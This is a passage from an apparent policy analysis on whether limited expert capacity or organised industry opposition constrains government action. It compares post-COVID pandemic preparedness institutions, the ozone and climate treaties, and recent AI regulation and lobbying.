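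Relying on a few people also has drawbacks. The Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) that Leung would leave both of her full-time jobs at the end of September for personal reasons, while continuing as an adviser. The government had no new AI adviser ready to name. By then, the institute also faced more demands than it had time to meet. On 7 September, the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had asked in July to meet the institute and had waited almost two months for confirmation.

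In the United States, suspicion of people from AI companies narrows the choice further. Most people who understand the strongest models learned about them at the few companies that build them, and the White House apparently held such a background against Burns. If CAISI excluded everyone with that background, it would have to choose among academics and people from nonprofits, who are also the field's main supervisors. Hiring from the companies takes fewer supervisors away from the field, but officials have to trust the recruits.

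There is a case for accepting these drawbacks. Wallich, interviewed in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, argues that the field and government capacity both need to grow faster because AI is advancing faster than oversight of it. Experts inside government can also do things outsiders can't, such as testing a model before release or correcting a minister's draft. But that benefit depends on somebody reading their advice. A researcher who left a supervising job for CAISI in June 2026 would have given up trainees to help with a decision that Bessent, Wiles and Sacks were arguing over among themselves.

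## Institutions that outlast attention: pandemic preparedness after 2020

An office that one government ignores can still be useful to the next if it has kept its staff. Governments created several new bodies and agreements in response to COVID-19. Public concern about the disease has been low since early 2023, long enough to see how these institutions have fared without public attention.

A founding law ought to help an office survive, because abolishing it requires a vote of the legislature. Multi-year funding can carry it past the first budget written after public interest fades. If it must publish reports on fixed dates, someone has to keep collecting the data, whoever is in power. It also helps to have users who would protest its closure, as state health departments would if their federal grants stopped. These are reasonable guesses more than established findings. Pandemic preparedness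 is badly placed to win users who would defend it, because the people a vaccine stockpile will save don't know in advance who they are and so can't lobby for it.

### Panic and neglect

Specialists called the problem "panic and neglect" before COVID-19. After the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the World Bank set up the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness, chaired by the former banker Peter Sands, to study how countries pay for preparedness. The group's report, *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* (2017), described a cycle in which governments spend heavily during an outbreak, lose interest when it ends, and are unprepared for the next one. The group made 12 recommendations for breaking the cycle, according to the World Bank's *After Ebola and Zika, Most Countries Still Not Prepared for a Pandemic* (2017).

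The "panic and neglect" pattern is more pessimistic than Anthony Downs's, in which most new programmes survive. Sands's group thought that preparedness declined after each outbreak until the next one began. Three years later, a much larger outbreak tested this idea.

### The $65 billion plan

On 3 September 2021 the White House published a plan to spend $65.3 billion over seven to ten years preparing the United States for future pandemics. Public concern had peaked eight months earlier in Pew's yearly polls. Eric Lander, the president's science adviser, compared the plan to the Apollo programme. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Call by Office of Science and Technology Policy Director* (2021), he said that the administration wanted at least $15 billion at once and was "very optimistic" about getting it.

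The White House's *American Pandemic Preparedness* (2021) proposed spending between $6.5 billion and $9.3 billion a year. The goal was for scientists to be able to design and test a vaccine against any human virus within 100 days of recognising the threat, and for factories to make enough for every American within 130. COVID-19 had cost the country an estimated $16 trillion, so a similar pandemic every 20 years would cost $800 billion a year on average. Even if the losses were only a tenth of that, the plan would pay for itself by preventing about an eighth of them.

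Congress was not persuaded. The administration first proposed $30 billion, according to The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness*, and then repeatedly proposed different amounts.

| Date | Preparedness money the White House wanted | Response in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | $65.3 billion over 7–10 years, with at least $15 billion at once | A House bill offered $15.8 billion, then $3 billion; the Senate did not take it up |
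| March 2022 | $88.2 billion over 5 years | The year-end spending law included no major new preparedness money |
| March 2023 | $20 billion over 5 years | A spending bill in March 2024 offered increases of tens of millions |

KFF's *Public Health Infrastructure and Pandemic Preparedness Provisions* (2021) reports that sponsors of the Build Back Better Act, President Biden's package of social and climate spending, halved the bill from $3.5 trillion to $1.75 trillion but cut its pandemic preparedness money by 81%. The House passed the bill on 19 November 2021, but the Senate never took it up, according to Ballotpedia's *Build Back Better Act*.

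Fading public attention can't be the whole explanation, since most Americans still called the coronavirus a top priority two months after that vote. Ritchie Torres, a Democratic congressman, told The Hill that preparedness had less organised advocacy than other causes and was not as "sexy" as climate change. One of the few groups lobbying for it, Guarding Against Pandemics, relied on the fortune of its founder's brother, Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange collapsed in November 2022. Republicans also argued that Congress had already provided billions in earlier relief bills.

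Those earlier billions did little for the long term. The Office of Management and Budget's *Report to Congress on Biodefense Activities* (2023) explains that most of the COVID-19 money was one-time emergency funding, so it did not raise the baseline for the following year's budget talks. In the same report, the administration requested the $88.2 billion as a special multi-year sum and $11.3 billion in ordinary annual funding, down from $12.1 billion. It attributed most of the decrease to lower COVID-19 costs and the timing of contracts. When Congress declined the special sum, only the smaller annual request remained.

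By March 2023 the request had fallen to $20 billion, according to Government Executive's *Coronavirus Roundup* (2023). A year later, Axios (2024) reported that much of Congress had moved on from pandemics. The spending bill that month included $65 million more for the Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), which pays companies to develop vaccines and treatments, and $15 million more for the national stockpile.

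### An office that Congress required

Congress passed the PREVENT Pandemics Act in December 2022, creating the White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) to advise the president and coordinate the many agencies involved. Biden signed it on 29 December as part of a larger spending package, according to AAMC's *Pandemic Preparedness Measures Passed as Part of FY 2023 Omnibus*. That was 23 months after concern peaked in Pew's polls, and most of that concern had gone by then.

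An office costs far less than a vaccine programme, which probably helped it get through Congress. In Axios' *Congress' pandemic prep effort receives mixed reviews* (2022), Tom Frieden, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), welcomed the law but feared that Congress would think it was done with the subject.

Paul Friedrichs, a retired general, started as the office's first director on 7 August 2023 (AABB, 2023). The office had 15 staff at its largest, in 2024. Think Global Health reported that all of them had left by the end of June 2025, less than 23 months after Friedrichs started, and that the Trump administration had not replaced them. The law still required the White House to maintain the office.

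A unit in the National Security Council, set up by a president and not required by law, did similar work. Trump disbanded it in 2018, according to KVIA, and Biden restored it by executive order on his first day in office. In 2025 it kept a small team under Gerald Parker, a biosecurity specialist, until staff left and Parker resigned in July. Some reports also describe Parker as head of OPPR, but Think Global Health says he never took up that post. OPPR, which Congress had required, emptied within weeks of the NSC unit.

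The administration also restaffed both offices at the same time. In early July 2026 it lent a health official, Sara Brenner, to OPPR and reappointed an epidemiologist, Rachel Idowu, to the security council. According to NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely*, the White House said that Brenner would help with several ongoing outbreaks, including a large Ebola epidemic in the Democratic Republic of Congo. This looks like the old cycle again, though two appointments are a smaller response than "panic" suggests.

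The office's empty year had practical effects. In 2025 Trump ordered new rules for experiments that could make germs more dangerous, with deadlines of up to 180 days. A year later the rules had not appeared, and a former official told NOTUS that the people responsible kept leaving. The office's playbook for outbreaks survived because staff passed it to the security council before they left.

### A weather service for epidemics

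The CDC announced its Center for Forecasting and Outbreak Analytics in August 2021, seven months after the peak of concern. It was one of the quickest new institutions to form because the idea and the money were already there. Two of its first leaders, Caitlin Rivers and Dylan George, had called in 2020 for an equivalent of the National Weather Service for infectious diseases. The president requested such a centre in a January 2021 memorandum, and money from the March 2021 relief law could pay for it. The centre formally opened in April 2022 with about $200 million.

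The centre also worked to gain users. In 2023 it promised up to $262.5 million over five years to 13 partners, including universities and health departments, to develop and test forecasting tools. These partners have a reason to object if the centre disappears.

Cuts in 2025 still reached the centre's own staff and damaged its efforts to predict outbreaks, according to Emory University's school of public health. The CDC as a whole lost about 3,000 employees between January and October 2025, according to its union's count, reported in Axios' *CDC cuts put injury tracking and prevention in limbo* (2025).

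The agency's budget held up much better than its workforce. Its main budget was $6.74 billion in 2025 and $6.71 billion in 2026, according to the CDC. The administration has asked Congress to cut it to $5.48 billion in 2027. Congress can refuse, but the administration can cut staff without a vote, and a forecasting centre can do little without forecasters even if it keeps its funding.

### The Pandemic Fund

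Poorer countries need laboratories, trained staff and disease surveillance before an outbreak, and in September 2022 governments and foundations launched the Pandemic Fund at the World Bank to help pay for them. They pledged $1.4 billion, against an estimated gap of $10.5 billion a year, according to Devex's *Pandemic preparedness fund launches with $1.4 billion in pledges*. The fund has a 21-member board and a secretariat at the bank. It began 20 months after the peak of concern, so its first appeal for new money, in 2024, came when few donors felt urgency. By the end of its pledging event in Brazil, it had raised $982 million of the $2 billion it sought, according to *Pandemic Fund secures nearly half of its $2 billion target* (Ravelo, 2024).

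By early 2026 the Pandemic Fund was supporting 67 projects that covered 128 countries, and applicants had asked for more than six times what it could give. The fund reports that it has "mobilized" $11.5 billion (Pandemic Fund, 2026). Of this, $4 billion is the countries' own spending and $6.1 billion comes from international partners. The remaining $1.4 billion or so is presumably the fund's own grants. Some of the partners' money would probably have gone to the same countries anyway.

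If the $10.5 billion estimate is right, the fund's grants covered roughly 4% of the gap of about $36 billion over its first three and a half years. The estimate is uncertain because it depends on what counts as preparedness. Published figures for the cost of preparing the whole world range from $10 billion to $204 billion a year.

KFF's *The Trump Administration’s Foreign Aid Review* records that the Trump administration cancelled or suspended American contributions to the Pandemic Fund. The fund survived because it has many donors, but it would be larger if its users were better organised. Devex's *Global Fund raised $11.34 billion with a surprising US pledge* reports that the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, an older body that Sands now runs, raised $11.34 billion of its $18 billion target at its latest pledging event. The United States promised $4.6 billion of that,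 although it was dismantling much of its foreign aid at the time. The Global Fund pays for medicine that millions of people already take. If it stopped, they would fall ill within months, and patients' groups would tell donors. The Pandemic Fund has no equivalent group to press its case, though it is also at a disadvantage because it is newer and has a smaller record.

### A treaty that waits for its annex

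At a special session in November 2021, ten months after the peak of concern, the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty. They set a deadline of May 2024, missed it, and adopted the Pandemic Agreement on 20 May 2025, more than five years after the WHO first described COVID-19 as a pandemic.

Small countries found the talks hard to follow. Larger countries send teams of health diplomats to Geneva and have more specialists at home. Many smaller ones have a single diplomat there covering health, human rights, migration and everything else, and some have nobody for health at all, according to an essay the University of Oslo published during the negotiations. From 2022 governments were also revising the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on outbreaks. They ran both talks at once as a compromise between those who wanted a new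 treaty and those who preferred to improve the old rules. Some of the same officials were also discussing a G20 pandemic fund, according to Medical Brief.

Wenham, Potluru and Massard da Fonseca (2024), in *Costing the intergovernmental negotiating body (INB) process*, tried to estimate the cost of these negotiations. They assigned a typical official salary to each listed delegate and assumed that delegates based in Geneva spent half their time on the treaty and a quarter on the regulations. On that assumption, a country with one diplomat in Geneva would have had a quarter of that person's time left for everything else. The estimate also included five full-time WHO staff at headquarters and one in each regional office.

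Wenham and colleagues estimated that the treaty talks up to 2024 cost about $201 million, of which $164 million was people's time and only $5 million was the cost of holding the meetings. The talks on the regulations added $56 million. The total of $257 million equals almost a fifth of the Pandemic Fund's grants. It is a rough figure that depends heavily on the assumptions about time, and they think it is too low.

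According to one delegation's statement, published by the newsletter Geneva Health Files, the treaty negotiators agreed at their first meeting not to hold parallel sessions, because these would shut some countries out. But as the deadline approached, the work split into separate streams, and smaller delegations had trouble keeping up.

Overstretched delegations were only part of the reason for the delay. Governments finished revising the regulations in June 2024, and the treaty negotiators met again that September with only one set of talks to attend and a shorter list of issues, but they still stalled. Think Global Health reported that they still disagreed on the main question of how countries should share dangerous germs and the benefits of studying them.

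To make a vaccine against a new virus, manufacturers need samples of the virus and its genetic sequence. The country that finds the virus can supply both, but it wants a guarantee that its own people will get some of the vaccine. Many developing countries shared information during COVID-19 and then waited while richer countries bought the first doses. Richer countries prefer looser commitments, arguing that strict ones might discourage companies from investing. Negotiators reached their agreement in 2025 by leaving this question to an annex that governments would negotiate separately.

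The climate negotiators of 1992 also postponed the hardest question, limits on emissions, but their convention could take effect while they argued about it. Governments cannot sign the Pandemic Agreement until they adopt its annex, and 60 of them must then ratify it before it takes effect.

Talks on the annex began in July 2025. Late that year, delegations mostly put their old wording back into the draft (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement On Hold*). In May 2026 they stopped without a deal and asked for up to another year (The Jakarta Post, *Gridlock as pandemic treaty talks fail to finish*, 2026). In September they were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover and which laboratories should take part. Some delegates saw no reason to rush, according to Ramakrishnan (*WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, 2026).

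African countries have proposed that samples and data stay with the country or region that collected them, and that manufacturers sign a contract to share benefits before they get access. At the November meeting, the Africa Group's spokesman rejected any system that guarantees access but leaves benefits optional (Cullinan, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, 2026). Governments now hope to adopt the annex in May 2027 (WHO, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*, 2026). By then the United States will have been out of WHO for more than a year. The Trump administration has said it will not be bound by the agreement, so the country with the largest vaccine industry would be outside the system.

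Urgency might have made governments compromise sooner, but poorer countries had reason to be careful. Once they promised to share pathogen samples quickly, they would lose their best means of getting anything in return.

### What the laws protected

The five attempts had very different legal forms, and the form does not predict which did best.

| Attempt | Legal basis | Months after January 2021 | State in late 2026 |
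|---|---|---|---|
| $65 billion plan | White House document that needed new spending laws | 8 | Mostly unfunded |
| Forecasting centre | Presidential memorandum and relief money | 7 | Weakened by staff cuts |
| White House office | Act of Congress | 23 | One official on loan |
| Pandemic Fund | Fund at the World Bank with voluntary pledges | 20 | Making grants without new American money |
| Pandemic Agreement | Treaty among WHO members | 10 | Adopted but not in force |

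The White House office had the firmest basis in American law, yet it lost all its staff. Its statute preserved a title for Brenner to take up in 2026, but Idowu's post returned the same month without a statute. Anyone counting organisations as Peters and Hogwood did might well miss the year when the office had no staff. A founding law, which CAISI still lacks, would probably protect an AI institute's name and claim to a budget better than its staff or influence.

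Law did protect reporting and some funding. American law requires ASPR (2026), the federal preparedness agency, to update a five-year budget plan for vaccines, drugs and other medical defences every year. In July 2026 the officials responsible reported that they would need another $66.9 billion by 2031, according to the College of American Pathologists' *Federal report highlights public health funding gap* (2026). This is close to the figure in the 2021 plan, though the two cover somewhat different things. The reporting requirement has kept the shortfall in front of Congress, but Congress has not provided the money. Congress has also kept funding health security programmes abroad, at $1.1 billion in 2026, after the administration asked for much less.

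Parts of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act expired in 2023 and Congress has still not renewed them, but the act's two main grant programmes continue to receive money each year. These grants pay for much of the preparedness work of hospitals and of state and local health departments. The act dates from 2006, and Congress renewed it in 2013 and 2019, both times with changes prompted by recent emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2024). ASTHO, the association of state health officials that published *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness*, presses Congress to renew the law, and every member of Congress represents a state that gets the grants. The White House office had a law in force but nobody outside Washington who depended on it, so having people who rely on a programme seems to have mattered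 more than having a current statute.

### Bodies that existed before 2020

The quickest successes of the pandemic came from institutions and research prompted by earlier outbreaks. BARDA dates from the 2006 law. According to the White House plan, scientists could design vaccines within days of seeing the new virus's genetic code because the government had funded nearly 20 years of coronavirus research after the SARS and MERS outbreaks. The first vaccine was ready after 314 days, whereas earlier vaccines had taken several years.

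The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) is a clear example of an institution that a small field built between emergencies. The Ebola epidemic of 2014–16 killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa. A promising vaccine had existed for about a decade, but no company expected to profit from it and nobody had paid for the large trials it needed. In July 2015 three vaccine specialists, Stanley Plotkin, Adel Mahmoud and Jeremy Farrar, proposed a $2 billion global fund to develop vaccines for such diseases before they spread. CEPI opened in January 2017 as a non-profit association under Norwegian law, with $460 million from Germany, Japan, Norway, the Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust.

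CEPI was already spending on vaccines against MERS, which is caused by a relative of the COVID-19 virus, when the new disease appeared. On 23 January 2020, a week before the WHO declared an emergency, it announced funding for three vaccine projects. It had contracts, reviewers and a list of capable laboratories, so it did not have to arrange these during the crisis.

Of the three projects, only Moderna's led to a widely used vaccine, and the American government would very likely have paid for that one anyway. Governments then spent far more on COVID-19 vaccines than CEPI could. CEPI was also much better prepared to develop vaccines than to get them to poor countries. COVAX, the dose-sharing scheme it helped to run, spent much of 2021 waiting for supplies that richer countries had bought first. This is the grievance behind the dispute over the annex.

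CEPI's record did not protect it from neglect either. In March 2022 it asked donors for $3.5 billion for its next five years, and they pledged about $1.5 billion. The Trump administration later withdrew American support. CEPI could carry on because it had other donors, but only the US government funds BARDA. In 2025 that government cancelled a contract for an mRNA vaccine against pandemic flu, as KFF Health News' *In Axing mRNA Contract, Trump Delivers Another Blow to US Biosecurity* reported, although BARDA's founding law was still in force.

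CEPI opened months after the end of the Ebola epidemic that inspired it. By then, most people outside West Africa had stopped thinking about it. CEPI had three years to hire staff and choose projects before they were urgently needed.

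## Is capacity the limit, or opposition?

CEPI made good use of its three quiet years partly because hardly anybody loses money when a charity pays for a vaccine against a rare disease. Limits on carbon emissions or on AI models would cost powerful companies a great deal. Governments may do little about such problems because the people who would pay for action resist it. If so, doubling the number of experts in a field would change little.

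### Two arguments

The argument that capacity is the limit runs as follows:

1. Officials are willing to act on a problem mainly during a burst of attention, which lasts a few years.
2. In that time they can adopt only what somebody has prepared, and they need experts to explain and adapt it.
3. Preparing proposals and training experts takes about as long as the burst, or longer.
4. So a field that starts with more people and better proposals will get more policy out of the same burst.

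The rival argument starts from who pays:

1. Serious action imposes large costs on a few industries, while the benefits go to the public at large, and often to people not yet born.
2. Those industries have more money than the researchers and keep lobbying after the public has lost interest.
3. Governments usually reject a proposal if influential groups, or the country as a whole, seem likely to lose by it.
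4. More research and more staff do little to change who loses.
5. So a larger field would get about as much policy as a small one.

The capacity argument may be right about timing and still be wrong that capacity is the limit, because a well-prepared proposal can lose a vote. The rival argument, that opposition is the limit, includes the doubtful claim that research doesn't change who stands to lose from a proposal. Researchers sometimes find a cheaper substitute, or convince a government that doing nothing will cost more than it thought.

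### Ozone: a small field that got its treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. Few people could check whether they were right. That December a senator who had held hearings on the subject estimated that perhaps a hundred scientists worldwide worked on the chemistry of the upper atmosphere, according to NASA's *The Case of Ozone Depletion* (2023). In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and on 16 September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve CFC production. Climate researchers had to wait until 12 years after the Villach workshop for binding targets.

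Most of the work behind the treaty came before the alarming discovery, so getting the treaty 28 months afterwards is only limited evidence that a small field's size isn't the main obstacle. In 1975 Congress required NASA to study the upper atmosphere, and from 1977 it also required NASA to report on the science every two years. The research budget, not counting satellites, rose from $7.5 million in the first year to between $20 million and $30 million a year in the early 1980s. Robert Watson, who ran the programme, thought officials were spending too much time on the differences between rival assessments, so he persuaded other agencies and the WMO to sponsor a single one. He brought 150 scientists from 11 countries into workshops in 1983 and 1984.

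This preparation let Watson move fast in 1987. He gave $400,000 to a Harvard chemist, whom NASA had funded for some time, to adapt a balloon instrument for a high-flying aircraft, and he used money he had saved for an emergency. Even so, the expedition's final results came after governments had signed.

The diplomats also had a head start. Government experts drew up an international plan to protect the ozone layer in March 1977, according to the WMO. Earth Magazine's *Montreal Protocol Signed* notes that the Vienna Convention, which let UNEP start negotiating a protocol, came two months before the paper on the ozone hole.

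Much of this happened without public attention. From 1977 to 1985, ten leading newspapers together seldom ran as many as 20 stories on ozone in a year, according to a count cited in Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*. In an American poll taken just after the Montreal signing, ozone ranked 14th of 28 environmental worries. The ozone field was small, but it had a steady budget and 13 years to prepare, so its success fits the capacity argument better than the 28 months suggest.

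Low costs and weak opposition also help to explain the treaty. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) counts fewer than half a dozen major CFC producers. The largest, DuPont, had nearly a quarter of world capacity in the mid-1970s. DuPont had resisted regulation and in 1980 helped to organise an industry lobby against it. Its chemists had already identified substitutes, but customers would not pay more for them while CFCs were legal, so the company stopped developing them. Americans had turned against CFC spray cans, and the government banned most of them in 1978. That left the industry with too many factories and poor profits.

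The ozone hole revived the threat of regulation. In June 1986 two DuPont scientists began to model the effect of rising production and concluded that it would damage the ozone layer, and that September the company publicly supported international limits. DuPont said it had followed the science. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that it also expected a worldwide limit to create a market for substitutes at five to ten times the price. Both explanations are plausible, but the substitutes had existed for years without changing the company's position, so the renewed threat of regulation probably changed it.

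The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, argues that costs and benefits explain most of the contrast between ozone and climate policy. The EPA estimated that the Montreal Protocol would bring the United States benefits worth $3,575 billion, from millions of skin cancers and cataracts avoided, for $21 billion, a ratio of 170 to 1. Even if no other country had joined, the benefits of cutting CFCs would have exceeded the costs by 65 to 1. Prominent studies of the Kyoto Protocol found that it would cost the United States more than the country would gain. Daniel Magraw, commenting on a 2008 version of the article, objected that the comparison understates how much the two problems differ, and that cost-benefit analysis is unreliable. The EPA's estimate runs to 2165, and the agency wanted strict controls, so the exact ratio is unreliable.

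| | Ozone, 1987 | Climate, 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Who would have to change | A few chemical companies and their customers | Coal, oil and gas companies, and everyone who burns their fuel |
| Substitutes | Known, though more expensive | Too expensive for most uses |
| Expected harm | Skin cancer, and a hole visible in satellite images | Gradual, and spread around the world |
| Estimates for the United States | Benefits far above costs | Costs above benefits in prominent studies |
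| Earlier agreements | Plan of action in 1977, Vienna Convention in 1985 | Framework convention in 1992 |

Low costs helped the ozone treaty partly because government economists could show that they were low. Reagan's budget office opposed strict limits on CFCs until the president's own Council of Economic Advisers found that the benefits far outweighed the costs. The official estimates on climate from 1990 and 1991, by contrast, conflicted with one another.

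### The Global Climate Coalition

In June 1989, a year after James Hansen's testimony, 16 organisations formed the Global Climate Coalition inside the National Association of Manufacturers, an American business group. Brulle (2022), in *Advocating inaction*, reports that the founders considered Hansen alarmist and wanted to avoid compulsory limits like those of the Montreal Protocol. The coalition had 43 members a month later and 79 by June 1991, including electricity, coal, steel, rail and oil interests.

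The Global Climate Coalition disputed the science, commissioned economic studies, ran publicity campaigns and lobbied politicians. Its first economic study appeared in July 1989, within weeks of its founding. According to the study, cutting emissions by 20% would raise electricity costs by 20% for industry and 15% for households. Paul Bernstein, who worked on several of the coalition's later studies, has said that the cost of doing nothing was deliberately not examined in full. The climate field had few economists who could respond to these studies.

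The coalition did much worse against the IPCC, where the field was strong. In December 1995 the panel concluded that humans were having a discernible influence on the climate. The coalition joined a public attack on Ben Santer, who led the chapter behind that conclusion, accusing him of removing references to uncertainty for political reasons. Bert Bolin, the panel's chairman, answered at once and in detail, and most delegates to the treaty talks dismissed the charges. The coalition's own scientists had told it that the sceptics' arguments were wrong. BP left the coalition in October 1996, and other large companies followed.

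The coalition's record in politics was mixed too. President Clinton's 1993 climate plan relied on voluntary measures, as the coalition had wanted, and in 1997 the coalition helped senators gather support for the 95–0 resolution against a treaty like Kyoto. But the coalition failed to prevent governments from agreeing in Berlin in 1995 to negotiate binding limits, or from adopting them at Kyoto two years later.

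It is hard to say how much the coalition changed. Brulle told Grist, in *How the Global Climate Coalition derailed climate action*, that it "achieved enormous success", but his paper lists other industry groups, large companies and conservative think tanks that also worked against limits. Some of the best evidence for the coalition's influence comes from its own reports and its publicity firm's promotional material, and both the coalition and the firm had reason to exaggerate. Officials preparing for a 2001 meeting noted that President Bush had rejected Kyoto "in part, based on input from you", but politicians often flatter their allies. A unanimous Senate vote and opposition from American unions also suggest that objections to the treaty went well beyond one lobby. In 1992, senior White House officials had refused binding targets even when their own agencies expected to come close to meeting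 them.

The coalition had more influence than its spending would suggest. It recorded spending $8.3 million between 1994 and 2001, which was 0.6% of what the American climate research programme requested for 1993 alone. A separate advertising campaign that the coalition ran with allies in 1997 cost another $13 million.

Expertise grew after 1992. Governments everywhere hired climate specialists, and Robin Haunschild and colleagues found that the number of climate papers doubled every five to six years. Yet global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels were more than 60% higher in 2024 than in 1992. This is the best evidence that capacity was not the main limit. But emissions might have risen faster without the added expertise, and few of the added papers were about passing laws or making clean energy cheaper. Solar power spread quickly once engineers and manufacturers had cut its price,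 which supports the view that cost matters most but also shows that trained people can lower it.

### AI: money on both sides

AI companies have expanded their political operations much faster than oil and coal companies did in the 1990s. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on lobbying in its 2023 federal filings and $2.22 million in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's spending rose from $280,000 to $3.53 million over the same periods (*KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, digi.no, citing the Financial Times). Older companies spend more. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). These totals cover all the companies' lobbying, including on competition law and data centres, so they overstate spending against AI safety rules.

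Election spending is easier to connect to regulation. Leading the Future is a network of super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. An OpenAI executive and investors in the company supplied much of its money. According to Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026), its aims include blocking state AI rules and punishing legislators who promote them. A rival network, Public First, favours regulation and received $20 million from Anthropic. The Intercept found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, according to a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Of this, $21.3 million went on supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who had written an AI safety bill in New York's legislature and who lost his primary.

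The industry did worse in November. White (2026) calculates in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that AI and cryptocurrency super PACs together spent $250 million, and that most of the money in competitive races backed losers. Stan reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026) that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost. These losses don't prove that the money was wasted, because a legislator who saw what happened to Bores may decide not to write a similar bill, and nobody can count bills that were never introduced.

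Several laws passed despite opposition. Large AI companies and investors fought a California bill that would have made developers of the most expensive models guard against catastrophes, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He asked a group of experts for advice, and exactly a year later he signed a milder law, which makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York enacted Bores's bill in December 2025, after the governor negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99–1 to drop a ban on state AI laws, though much of the industry wanted the ban. In these cases opponents did more to weaken laws than to prevent them, and in California outside experts' work helped a law pass on the second attempt.

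### Divided experts

Opponents of AI regulation have also benefited from disagreement among AI researchers. When the pause letter appeared in March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had together written a well-known paper on the dangers of language models, replied that it focused on imaginary future risks. They wanted governments to deal with harms already happening, such as the exploitation of workers, the use of people's data without consent and the concentration of power in a few companies. Before the Bletchley Park summit, more than 100 organisations complained that the British government had shut out the people AI was most likely to harm. People who worry about catastrophe answered that governments could address both, and that it would be too late to start after a disaster.

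Other scientists, such as Yann LeCun, then at Meta, thought the talk of catastrophe was wrong. The Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported California's 2024 bill, while Fei-Fei Li, another leading AI scientist, opposed it. Newsom then chose Li to help lead his expert group.

The disagreement is sincere, unlike some of the doubt that the Global Climate Coalition spread, but it can similarly give officials an excuse to wait when they hear eminent scientists contradict one another. The disagreement also wastes scarce staff, since each side needs its own policy specialists, who spend some of their time answering the other side.

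The damage may be smaller than both sides fear. In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risks from AI did not make people less worried about its present harms. Both sides also want independent testing and more openness from companies, and both had reason to oppose the ban on state laws.

### How the two limits work together

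Opponents need time to organise. Kraft (2000), in *U.S. Environmental Policy and Politics*, describes how Congress passed most of the main U.S. environmental laws in the 1970s, with support from both parties, before the bitter conflicts of the 1980s and 1990s. The Global Climate Coalition formed within a year of Hansen's testimony, 20 months before treaty talks began. Leading the Future, the AI industry's main election fund, did not appear until August 2025, more than two years after the pause letter. In the meantime, Senate leaders held nine private forums on AI and published a policy roadmap, but Congress passed no general law on AI safety. Technology companies were already influential, and their executives attended the forums, so Congress might have done no more with better advice. But before the fund existed, Congress never had to decide whether to pass a well-developed bill.

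An invented example shows why speed matters so much. Suppose a bill needs experts to draft and defend it, and must then survive lobbying. A thinly staffed field can supply those experts half the time, and a well-staffed one always can. The bill has an 80% chance of surviving the lobbying before opponents organise and a 20% chance afterwards.

| | Vote before opponents organise | Vote after opponents organise |
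|---|---|---|
| Thin staffing | 40% | 10% |
| Good staffing | 80% | 20% |

Better staffing raises the bill's chance of passing by 40 percentage points before opponents organise but by only 10 afterwards, so anyone studying only the later votes would conclude that staffing hardly matters. If better staffing also gets the bill to a vote before opponents organise, its chance rises from 10% to 80%, and that gain can't be meaningfully divided between capacity and avoiding opposition.

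A shortage of staff also weakens a field's replies. The IPCC could defend Santer because it had a respected chairman and a record of how the chapter was written, but the field had too few economists to contest the coalition's cost estimates. An expert office under orders not to publish, as CAISI was in 2026, can't correct a company's claims.

### Telling them apart

To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to compare cases with similar opposition but different staffing. Thomas Birkland's comparison of earthquakes and hurricanes comes close, because the earthquake specialists were much better organised. Builders and property owners might resist stricter codes after either kind of disaster, but Birkland did not match the cases for strength of opposition.

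American states would make better pairs, because many consider similar AI bills and face the same national lobby, but some legislatures have scientists on their staff and others have almost none. The better-staffed states probably differ in other ways, such as being richer, so a lottery would be a fairer test. A fellowship programme that gets more requests from legislators for visiting scientists than it can fill could choose the offices at random. Offices that get a scientist should introduce more bills in either case, but they should get more passed only if capacity is the limit.

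It would also help to study the reverse case, in which opposition changes but the field doesn't. DuPont, for example, dropped its opposition to CFC limits in 1986, but the discovery of the ozone hole had changed the politics a year earlier, so the two effects are hard to separate.

Climate change, pandemic preparedness and AI are not enough to show whether capacity or opposition is the limit. They differ in cost, opposition, staffing and how long the attention lasted, so there are more possible explanations than cases. The American pandemic plan of 2021 was detailed and no industry organised against it, but Congress still declined to fund most of it, so a high cost may be enough to stop a proposal even without organised opposition. The three cases are also famous partly because things went slowly or badly. Researchers would be much less likely to study a small field that received sudden attention,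 got what it asked for and returned to its work.
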